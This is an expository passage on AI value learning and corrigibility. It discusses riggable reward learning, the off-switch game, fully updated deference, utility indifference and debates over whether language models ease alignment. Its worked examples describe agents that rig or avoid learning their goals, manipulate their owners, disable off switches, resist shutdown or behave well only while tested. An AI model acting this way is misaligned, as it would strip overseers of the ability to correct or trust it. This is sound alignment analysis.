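So it forces the signal, and would do so for any penalty below 6. It doesn't need to be sure what she will press. If she will press 1 with probability p, leaving her alone has an expected value of 4p + 10(1 − p), so forcing is better whenever p is above one sixth.

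The value-learning formula doesn't prevent this. It scores each future by the goal that will be correct in that future, so the forced future gets a higher score.

### Motivated value selection

The agent's current values influence which values it later acquires, which Armstrong calls "motivated value selection". The agent might question people who are likely to give a convenient answer, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions, bribes or threats. Armstrong also mentions the trolley problem. People react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple examples could present whichever version produced examples that suited its current values.

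An agent can also manipulate its values by not asking about them. In Armstrong's example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it considers each equally likely to be the right goal. It has worked out that anyone it asks will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause the deaths, for an expected score of 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would ask, because asking would score 3 instead of 1.5.

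Armstrong's remedy borrows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. A detective who is certain that tomorrow's laboratory report will convince her of the butler's guilt should already be convinced. Similarly, an agent that knows what its values will be should have those values now. For every candidate utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(C(u)) after a ] = P(C(u)) now

where C(u) again means that u is the correct one. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn a great deal. If it gives a goal a probability of 0.7, a letter might raise that to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, provided that it expects the rise three times as often as the fall. But no action may shift the average.

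Under this condition, the gardening robot must already give U1 a probability of 1, because it knows what the owner would press. Forcing a 0 would not change that probability, so the robot would still grow vegetables, but for a score of 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 4. It therefore leaves the button alone.

The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option. It expects somebody to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". This favours neither cake nor death, so the average probabilities stay at 0.5. But the agent would then have to make one hard item instead of three easy ones, which would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would again avoid the answer.

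Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact h, including "cake is the hard option". This closes the gap, but he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition, and suspects that it may be too strict to be useful. The condition also removes any extra incentive to learn. Designers might want a new system to seek out its operators' values, but an agent with that preference will sometimes have reason to avoid people who might make it unlearn something.

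*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* takes a different route for reward signals, and removes the incentive to tamper by constraining the agent's actions.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties that a learning process can have. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

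A reward-learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it expects to end up with. For example, a child who asks a parent which career to pursue can rig the answer if she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", because she can choose which parent to ask.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment fix the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it. In symbols,

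P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ. If the parents always agree, the child's learning has this form.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child then has an even chance of each career whichever parent she asks, so she can't rig the result. But when her parents disagree, her choice of which one to ask still decides her career.

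A chess example shows how badly this can go. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it aims for its own side to lose. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

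Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The uninfluenceable process can still assign rewards that nobody asked for. For the child with independent parents, their construction gets the averages right, but it gives the world in which both parents say "banker" a reward of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

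The gardening robot's process is riggable, since the robot chooses between U0 and U1 by choosing whether to force the signal. Laying the lawn without touching the button would avoid the penalty of 1 and so be better under either goal, but the robot accepts the penalty only to make lawn the official goal. The paper proves that every riggable process would lead to a sacrifice of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions.

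Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour could write one itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message doesn't change the reward function it has to maximise. Under the same rule, the robot's goal is whatever the owner would have pressed at noon had the robot not been switched on. The owner would have pressed 1, so the robot grows vegetables.

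With an uninfluenceable learning process, the owner loses most of her ability to correct the robot. If she saw the first vegetable bed, hated it and pressed 0, the press wouldn't count, because without the robot there would have been no bed to hate. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable one must get much more right beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

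### Parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating the child's choice on a four-by-three grid. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, was one step from the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, was one step in the opposite direction. The father stood one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and the agent learned its goal when it first reached a parent. If it asked neither parent, it gave each goal a probability of one half.

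The researchers trained two agents with Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated each training run 1,000 times. The standard agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it reached first. For the counterfactual agent, the correct goal was what the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her. The researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer.

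| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same as each other | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

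The second row is the most worrying. The standard agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it didn't ask, half of its goal was still to be a banker, so it valued taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the first row, it walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict.

The third row depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had used the father's answer as the standard, the agent that asked him would have done better. The researchers also built these traps into the grid, and its parents were squares that returned fixed answers. So the experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the loopholes the theory predicts, but not how often a system trained on real users' feedback would find them, or how much it would do to change what those users say.

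### Questions that change the answer

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that asking real people about their preferences helps to form them. In a well-known experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the odds were identical. People's preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to like the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak.

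This makes it hopeless to forbid a system all influence over people. Such a system couldn't ask a question, warn anybody about arsenic in a well, or finish a garden that the owner might grow to love. It also makes the counterfactual rule harder to apply. The owner may have no view about vegetables until somebody asks, and may answer differently when the alternative is described as "a lawn for the children" than as "a lawn to mow every week". Designers would have to choose the wording of the imaginary question, and that choice would affect the goal.

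One cautious alternative is to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran attribute this criterion to Carroll and colleagues, who model people's changing preferences as part of the system's environment. Doing nothing always passes the test, and almost any useful action would look bad to some possible future self, so a system following this criterion would often do nothing.

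Kanwal and Tran think designers should govern the influence instead of trying to abolish it. They note that it already affects people on a large scale. In one experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changes to what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies show that platforms affect people, but they don't show that any system was steering its users towards goals that were easier to satisfy.

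Their proposal has a system improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints. The system should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, leave her with a life she endorses afterwards, limit how much it changes her preferences, avoid adding to her factual errors, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limit on influence compares her expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

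Δ(t) = distance( E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀] )

Here θ_t stands for her preferences at time t. The total of Δ over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ must never exceed a maximum δ. Suppose her liking for lawns would stay at 3 out of 10 without the robot, and the robot raises it by half a point a week. The differences over four weeks are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5, so the robot would exceed a budget of B = 4.

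The formula has two flaws. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ measures how far her preference has moved from the baseline. With δ = 1, the robot could shift it by 0.9 overnight, but not by 1.5 over a year. Because Δ compares averages, it also misses some manipulation. If the robot had an even chance of pushing her preference up or down by 3 points, her expected preference would stay the same and Δ would be zero. Similarly, in the chess example, the average stayed the same while the agent reversed its goal.

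She judges the result by preferences the system has helped to form, so the constraint that she should endorse it relies heavily on the limit on influence. That limit depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of non-intervention would protect an addiction just as it would a considered belief. They present the five constraints as one possible set, with the measurements and tolerances still to be chosen.

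### The off switch

People also need to be able to stop a system after its learning has gone wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. As in an assistance game, the robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

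Suppose the gardening robot plans to cut down an old pear tree. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner valuing this at +3, because she would enjoy the extra light, and 0.4 to her valuing it at −5, because she loves the tree.

| Robot's choice | If she wants the light | If she loves the tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell the tree at once | 3 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
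| Tell her and wait | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |

If she never makes a mistake, waiting is the robot's best choice, worth 1.8 more than its next-best option of switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision carries information about the plan. The robot would have no such reason to leave itself exposed to a lightning strike that was equally likely to stop good plans and bad ones.

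The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and disappears once it is certain. If it is 99% sure that she wants the light, felling the tree at once is worth 2.92 and waiting is worth 2.97. If it is certain, both are worth 3.

The robot has less reason to defer if its owner makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the right decision 90% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. At the original odds, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.42, so the robot still defers. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth only about 2.67, because she is much more likely to block a good plan by mistake than to catch a bad one. The robot would do better to disable the switch. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that is confidently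 wrong would reason the same way about an adult.

Their analysis of imperfect people assumes a particular pattern of mistakes and a bell-shaped distribution for the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. A robot with no information about what the owner wants is safe to interrupt but can't choose a plan worth showing her. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

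### Deference that runs out

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this matters because a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot can find out whether the owner wants the light by reading her old letters, which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. If it disables the switch, reads the letters and fells the pear tree only if she wants the light, the expected value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7. That is slightly less than deferring to a faultless owner (1.8), but more than deferring to one who is right 90% of the time (1.42). If the owner is right 90% of the time, the robot therefore expects to serve her better by not letting her interfere.

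Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection to relying on uncertainty. In its example, a system considers three possible goals and starts to pursue the first. When the programmers walk towards the off switch, the system infers that the first goal was wrong and considers the other two equally likely. If it could achieve a value of 5 by splitting its efforts between them, and people could achieve 7 without it because they know which goal is correct, shutting down is better. But if the system could achieve 9 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knew the correct goal, and then pursuing that goal, it would avoid shutdown. It has this reason as soon as it foresees that it will learn more, well before it is certain which goal is correct.

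That would be fine if the system ended up with the right goal. But the owner's letters may complain about the shade and never mention that her father planted the tree. A robot whose rule for interpreting letters doesn't account for such omissions will become certain that she wants the tree gone, and she will no longer be able to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a system meant to optimise people's preferences is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is.

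A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that a system which learns well enough will eventually know people's wishes better than they can express them, so it shouldn't defer forever. Arbital accepts a version of this. If designers could write a meta-rule for learning that reliably arrived at people's true values, they could switch the system on and let it improve itself. The disagreement is about how likely designers are to get the meta-rule right. Since nobody had written a satisfactory one, uncertainty is useful for making a system cautious early on but is a poor safeguard against a mistake in the meta-rule.

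According to Arbital, giving the system uncertainty that it can never resolve would not keep it deferring to people. The system defers only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects the correct goal, but then it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes that their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer to them. It would average over the goals it can't distinguish and pursue the result like any fixed goal.

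### Building corrigibility separately

If learning doesn't reliably produce deference, designers have to supply it another way. This is the problem of corrigibility, which includes getthe system to accept shutdown and not manipulate its operators. The problem arises even when the system learns from labelled examples. Soares describes a system that currently gives high ratings to smiling animatronics and can foresee that more labels would lower those ratings. If it can modify itself, it may remove the code that learns from labels, because that leads to more animatronics. Programmers could try to protect that code, but he wouldn't trust the protection against a system powerful enough to understand and alter itself. He wants the system to give a low rating to removing the code, and wrote in 2015 that nobody had a complete proposal for achieving this.

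Armstrong offers a partial one, which makes the system indifferent to having its goal changed. When a signal switches the system from goal u to goal v, its new score becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

The correction subtracts the score the system expects from its new goal and adds the score it would have expected from the old one. Suppose the gardening robot is laying lawn and expects to score 10, but a signal would switch it to vegetables, from which it would expect 4. After the switch, its score is its vegetable units minus 4 plus 10, which averages 10. Giving up 1 unit to block the signal would therefore only lower its expected score.

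Indifference has awkward side effects. Until the signal arrives, the robot's only goal is more lawn, so it would dig up every vegetable seedling for a tiny strip of extra turf, even if it knew that growing vegetables would become its goal by noon. It wouldn't try to press the owner's button, but it wouldn't protect the button either, and might use the wiring for parts. It could also build other robots that lack the goal-changing mechanism. Armstrong accepts that designers would need to add more active safeguards, and that a preference for learning would upset the balance that makes the system indifferent.

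Operators want an off switch because an AI's reasoning about values may be wrong in ways it can't detect, and Arbital looks for a system that shares this reason. Such a system would have to believe that its conclusions would still be wrong after it had considered all the evidence, including people reaching for the switch. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses to be in. The man can't escape by thinking again, because Death has already taken that into account. The AI could still shut down, the one choice its faulty reasoning couldn't spoil. Some decision theories can represent the man's predicament, but Arbital is unsure whether any would produce reasoning that designers could use.

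## Understanding human values and being directed by them

A system can represent in great detail what people want without pursuing any of it, which is one reason people need an off switch.

Human beings show that learning what one was made for doesn't create a motive to do it. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex because they had more children, so in a loose sense the pleasure was "intended" to serve reproduction. As Soares points out, people who learn this don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that shaped their desires but keep the desires. Soares also warns against treating natural selection as a person. Unlike natural selection, developers can look for a wrong desire during training and try to correct it.

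Suppose a hotel-booking system predicts how much a customer, Priya, would enjoy each of three hotels and how much commission each hotel would pay.

| Hotel | Priya's enjoyment, out of 10 | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Inn by the harbour | 9 | £10 |
| Chain hotel on the ring road | 5 | £25 |
| Casino hotel | 3 | £40 |

A system that picks the hotel it predicts Priya will enjoy most books the inn, while one that picks the hotel with the highest commission books the casino hotel, even though both have the same information about her. Making the second system better at predicting her enjoyment wouldn't help her, and it could hurt her, because the system would be better at choosing which details to leave out of the hotel's description.

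Both systems contain a rule M that works out Priya's preferences from data D about her. The first system uses the result, M(D), as its goal, while the second treats it as just another fact about the world, like the price of a taxi.

### Too clever to misunderstand

An old objection to stories about disastrous machines is that the machine has to be both brilliant and stupid. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made this argument about a "Maverick Nanny", a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also see that nobody meant for it to do that.

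Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered this kind of objection in an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Matthew Barnett quotes the central passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Programmers write the first version's utility function while they understand human values poorly, and that poor understanding still drives the machine's actions long after the machine understands those values perfectly. If they added an instruction to drop the original goal once the machine knows better, they would have to code that instruction too, and Bensinger says there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what they meant.

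Loosemore and Bensinger seem to have different machines in mind. Loosemore's interprets an order in English using everything it has learned, while Bensinger's has a goal that programmers fixed in code before it had learned anything. The dopamine drip would be a very odd mistake for Loosemore's machine. But the design has to make the machine act on a good interpretation of the order, and Loosemore assumes that it does.

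Bensinger's title is easy to misread because, as Barnett notes, the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given but ignores the intention behind it. Barnett separates this from a second failure, in which the instructions are fine but whoever receives them doesn't want to obey. Either failure could put Priya in the casino hotel. The programmer might have written "choose by commission", believing that guests pay more for hotels they like. Or she might have tried to train the system to choose by enjoyment and ended up with one that chooses by something else.

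In a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, Soares wanted researchers both to design a good process for learning the objective and to make sure that the part of the system that searches for plans is correctly connected to the learned objective.

### Pointing at a concept

Connecting the booking system to Priya's enjoyment takes one line of code because its table has a column with that label. A trained neural network may contain something that works like a concept of enjoyment, but that concept would be unlabelled and spread over millions of numbers set during training.

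Abram Demski, in *The Pointers Problem*, asks how a small amount of information could "point at" human values so that a system would then do its best to learn them. This is again the search for a short M. In machine learning, developers would have to point with a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Much research assumes that the right loss function would divide a person into wants, beliefs and irrational habits. Designers could then combine the wants with better beliefs and planning. Demski doubts that wants and beliefs can be separated so neatly, and the case of Nora and the cake showed that her behaviour alone doesn't determine the division.

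Demski's essay is partly a commentary on an essay by John Wentworth, who claimed that human values depend on latent variables in people's model of the world. A latent variable is something people assume in order to explain what they observe. For example, people notice that low mood, bad sleep and loss of appetite go together, and they explain this by depression. But many psychologists think these symptoms strongly reinforce one another and have no single underlying cause.

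Suppose an AI models each of those problems and the links between them, but has no variable for depression. People can't follow its model and just want depression gone. The AI's more detailed knowledge ought to make it better at helping, but the thing they want it to remove doesn't appear in its model. If it aims instead to make people believe that depression has gone, it will deceive them, and if it adopts their cruder model, it loses the knowledge that made it useful.

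Wentworth suggested translating between the two models, much as the diamond-maker had to find carbon atoms again among protons and neutrons. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then detect the failure rather than use the least bad one. He argues that people can't check the AI's model of depression, but they can form a view on whether its estimates track the truth. Most people would trust a psychiatrist with a research doctorate and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression over their own guesses, even if they couldn't follow the theory. Demski therefore proposes that the AI pursue people's values using models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about.

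The estimates have to track the truth rather than people's opinion of it. Otherwise the AI would have the same reason to deceive people as the system that abandoned its operator's friend and reported that the friend was safe.

People sometimes wouldn't trust their own first answer about what they value. Demski adapts an example of Wentworth's, in which nearly everyone tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy and justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways of doing so. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep the old rules and drop the explanation, or give up everything they had justified by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. They might also go through their values one at a time. An AI that understood them perfectly could predict which they would do, but if they didn't trust their first reaction, they wouldn't want the AI to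 act on that prediction. They would want help thinking it through, which again requires choosing how to extrapolate their values.

Finding the right concept isn't enough. Demski distinguishes an easy problem of "wireheading" from a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent takes control of its own reward button. Designers can prevent this by having the agent rate each plan by its predicted results before acting, so that a plan to hold down the button earns nothing for the presses themselves. In the hard problem, the agent points at human values correctly but then changes the humans, as the gardening robot did when it persuaded its owner to want a lawn.

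### What GPT-4 changed

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly, and many people asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should now expect alignment to be easier. Barnett argued that it should, but stressed that he wasn't claiming the institute's researchers had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

Barnett's argument is about "value identification", which means producing an explicit function that rates how good outcomes are about as accurately as an ordinary person would. He thinks this asks for more than understanding, because a system that merely understands might lie when asked or say nothing. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, in a form people could read, and generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said. He expected developers to be able to describe or show an outcome to one of GPT-4's successors, ask whether the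 outcome was good, and use the answers as an adequate value function. They would still have to get a system to care about maximising that function.

Critics might reply that a superintelligence needs something much better than an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett finds this inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building and a genie throws her out of it. The wish left out her health and much else that he valued. His brain contained all of those judgements, so a function that matched it would have saved her. Barnett reads CEV as the best outcome to hope for, not the minimum for survival.

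A commenter offered a short version of the argument that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate: the message that points to human values is now very short, because a program can "call GPT and ask it what's good". This is the inequality from the discussion of meta-rules, with a trained model G in place of the data:

K(U | G) ≤ K(M) + c

M is now perhaps a line or two long. Another commenter replied that "Dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up" is also a short program, and nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks the background to a decision and can't take in all of it, while a language model inside the system could have access to the system's information and judge every step.

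They are right about speed and context, but the telephone example is still a fair point about reliability. A system that searches hard enough will find the rare terrible plans that its judge rates highly, just as a search for persuasive arguments turns up invalid ones. A judge as good as a person is good enough for ordinary decisions, but whether it is good enough for Barnett's purpose depends on how hard the system searches and what else restrains it.

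### The replies

Yudkowsky said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting whether a person would give something a thumbs-up. In his reply to Barnett, he distinguishes getting a "shape" into a system's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and he considers prediction the easy part in theory. He thinks the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes the shape that has to enter the preferences so large. He compares progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be part of the machine if anyone could build one but don't solve the problem that prevents building it.

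The analogy assumes a lot, since physics rules out perpetual motion but nothing comparable rules out giving a system a goal it has learned. It does show how little Yudkowsky thinks better predictions help with preferences.

In the same discussion, he thought it was slightly good news that language models might become central to AI, since they might reason in sentences that people can read. He thought the general success of deep learning was much worse news, because it is so opaque. He also wouldn't want a model's predictions of moral conversation to run the world. He would prefer goals such as low impact, which he said were missing from the training text because people don't hold them as values. A commenter replied that people write about low impact and corrigibility, so the text does contain those concepts. Both could be right, since people may write about a disposition that hardly anyone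 has.

Bensinger gave a reason to expect that a system could develop accurate beliefs but the wrong preferences. False beliefs make a system fail at many kinds of tasks, so training that rewards success tends to remove them. He described this in the discussion as reality "bites back". But a system with the wrong preferences can predict the economy just as well as one with the right ones. A system with half of the skills it needs will also tend to seek the rest, but having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half.

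One commenter objected that developers decide which failures training penalises. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, a system that behaves badly loses as many points as one that gets its facts wrong. Training can also refine a crude value. A system that has learned never to lie will lose points when it refuses to deceive a murderous regime, and so learn the exception.

Bensinger answered that training responds to behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers want a system to make diamond, but its goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it predicts that making diamond is the best way to be allowed to do so. It will make as much diamond as the developers want, leaving no behaviour for training to correct.

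The same could happen with the booking system. Suppose its developers inspect every booking during a trial period and shut down any system that books an unsuitable hotel. A system whose goal is long-run commission will send Priya to the inn throughout the trial. If both systems are certain to pass, the trial gives no evidence about which one the developers have. If they thought the two equally likely before the trial, they should still think so afterwards.

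This argument applies only to a system that plans ahead and can tell that it is being tested. Such a system could behave perfectly in training and still have the wrong aim, but the argument leaves open how often training produces one. Bensinger claims only that good behaviour in training doesn't settle whether a system has the right aims, which is easier to defend than the claim that good behaviour is a sign of bad aims.

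Soares remembered the institute's position much as Yudkowsky did. In a remark that Barnett quotes, he says people had always expected an AI to learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". He had also long thought that most of the alignment problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all.

The record supports each side on a different point. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", so Barnett is right that the institute saw specification as a difficulty in its own right. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science in general. But they clearly saw getting an AI to care about human values as a separate problem, and feared it more.

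### What the complexity thesis had claimed

The complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values have no short description, is compatible with a short meta-rule that points to those values. A language model that judges outcomes well fits the thesis because the long description is inside the model. One line of code can call a network with 100 billion parameters, but storing the network at 16 bits per parameter takes 200 gigabytes. If a network small enough to attach to an email could judge unfamiliar cases as well as people do, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

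The thesis also did not predict that machines would fail to learn human values, or that a machine that had learned them would ignore them. Those claims need separate arguments. Barnett reaches almost the same conclusion, that the complexity argument shows an AI must learn human values instead of having them written in by hand, but gives little evidence about how hard alignment is beyond that.

A year later, Barnett restated his main point without the institutional history. He wrote that many people who worried about AI around 2015 pictured a machine that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. He thought this picture fit language models poorly, because they usually carry out a request in the way the user meant. But an assistant that respects people's intentions on 999 jobs out of 1,000 fits his description and could still do great harm on the remaining one. He was also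 describing the models he had seen by then, which weren't given the freedom or the long tasks that developers have since given AI agents.

### When the goal enters the machine

A 2025 dispute was about what Bostrom meant by writing a goal in code. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines programmers who give a machine the goal of making people happy and protest when it starts wiring up brains. He answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

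One participant claimed that language models had proved Bostrom wrong, because they understand people's goals long before they are superintelligent. Others were baffled, since the sentence says outright that the AI understands. The participant then explained that his complaint was about the order of events:

- In Bostrom's story, programmers define happiness in code at the start. A good representation of happiness appears only later, inside a machine that is already too powerful to correct.
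- With language models, a fairly good representation appears in a network that developers can still retrain, before anyone has to settle the final goal.

This is a strained reading of Bostrom's sentence, but it identifies a real change, which also matters to the Loosemore dispute. A pretrained language model has some idea of what "friendly" means, while the young machine Bensinger described had none, so its programmers couldn't tell it to be friendly.

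The critics replied that a representation can exist without anyone being able to use it. Human brains have always contained good representations of happiness, but this has never helped programmers write one down. Researchers can observe which activity inside a network goes with which behaviour, but one critic thought this was far from extracting a concept and giving it to another system as a goal. The critic also doubted that any current model's concept of human values would remain accurate if a system optimised hard for it.

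The participant partly agreed. He expected naive training on a language model's judgements to go badly, and he rejected the idea that alignment would happen by default. But he claimed that a problem nobody had known how to approach, even in principle, had become a tricky one. That seems about right for the step from having no representation of human values to having some, but it has much less bearing on whether the system that finally acts will have that representation as its aim.

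### Reward models

The reward model is a common way of putting a learned representation of people's judgements to use. Raters look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A network then learns to give each answer x a score R(x), so that

P(raters prefer x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y) − R(x)))

This treats the raters as noisily rational, with β = 1 and R in place of Q. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. A commenter on Barnett's essay points out that in one well-known version, the reward model starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it begins with whatever that model has learned about people.

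This is a meta solution by the definition above. The developers write M, which specifies how to collect comparisons and fit scores to them. The comparisons are D, and different raters would produce different scores. But after training ends, R stays fixed until someone retrains it.

The finished language model doesn't consult R before it answers, either. R's scores shaped its behaviour during training, but that doesn't settle what guides it now. The model's behaviour can therefore differ from what people value for several reasons. Raters may prefer answers that aren't good for anyone. R may predict the raters' preferences badly. The language model may have learned some other aim that merely produced high scores in training.

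Better understanding mostly helps with the second of these errors. Suppose 70% of raters prefer flattery to honest criticism. A crude reward model might miss this preference, but a more accurate one will learn it and score flattery about 0.85 points higher (ln(0.7 / 0.3)). Because these scores reflect the raters' preferences better, the language model trained on them will be worse.

A model trained this way also uses new data once it is deployed. When a user asks it to "tidy up" a report, it has to infer whether she wants the spelling corrected or the argument rewritten. Training has frozen in a habit of serving whoever is asking, but what that habit produces changes from one user to the next. The system is therefore partly a frozen learned goal and partly a do-what-I-mean design.

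### Goals written in ordinary language

If a model understands English, developers might simply tell it what to value. In *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposes instructing it to do what some chosen person X, from before the arrival of superintelligence, would have wanted after careful thought. A more capable system would interpret this instruction better. It would have no reward signal to seize, and it would gain nothing by manipulating X now, because the instruction refers to X's wishes at an earlier date.

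A commenter recognised this as a one-person version of CEV. Like CEV, it doesn't specify what kind of careful thought counts. It also depends on X. Trott admits that the system might resist being switched off if it concluded that X would have wanted it to resist.

The other difficulty is getting the sentence to have any effect. Trott had in mind a very good language model that nobody had trained to follow instructions. Such a model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. One critic observed that, given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", it should write fiction, because that is what would follow those words on the internet. The more capable the model is, the better it will distinguish that title from the start of a real factory's notes. Likewise, if given an instruction to serve X's considered wishes, it should write what usually follows such an instruction, which may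 be a story about an AI that betrays X.

Training a model to follow instructions largely removes this objection. But the sentence then affects the model's behaviour because of that training, so developers are relying on a trained habit whose exact content they don't know.

Developers also write longer documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Because these documents are in ordinary language, a single page can mix hardcoded rules with meta-rules. Three invented instructions show how the two kinds of rules differ.

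| Instruction | What the developers have settled | What the model has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Never help anyone make a nerve agent." | Which outcome to avoid | Whether a request would lead to it |
| "If a request is unclear, do what the user most plausibly intends." | Whose intention counts | What this user intends |
| "Give advice that the user would still endorse after thinking it over." | That considered judgement beats a passing wish | What the user would conclude, and what counts as thinking it over |

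The nerve-agent rule is an object-level prohibition, like Asimov's First Law. Its problems are somewhat less severe than those of a rule written in code, because a model that reads English already has an ordinary understanding of "help". The instruction about unclear requests is an example of do-what-I-mean. The one about endorsement is a limited form of extrapolated volition, and it leaves the model to answer the developers' hardest question.

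Instructions can also conflict. If a user clearly intends to make a nerve agent, the prohibition conflicts with the rule about intentions, and which one takes priority is part of M. Developers have to write that priority by hand or leave the model to work it out from examples.

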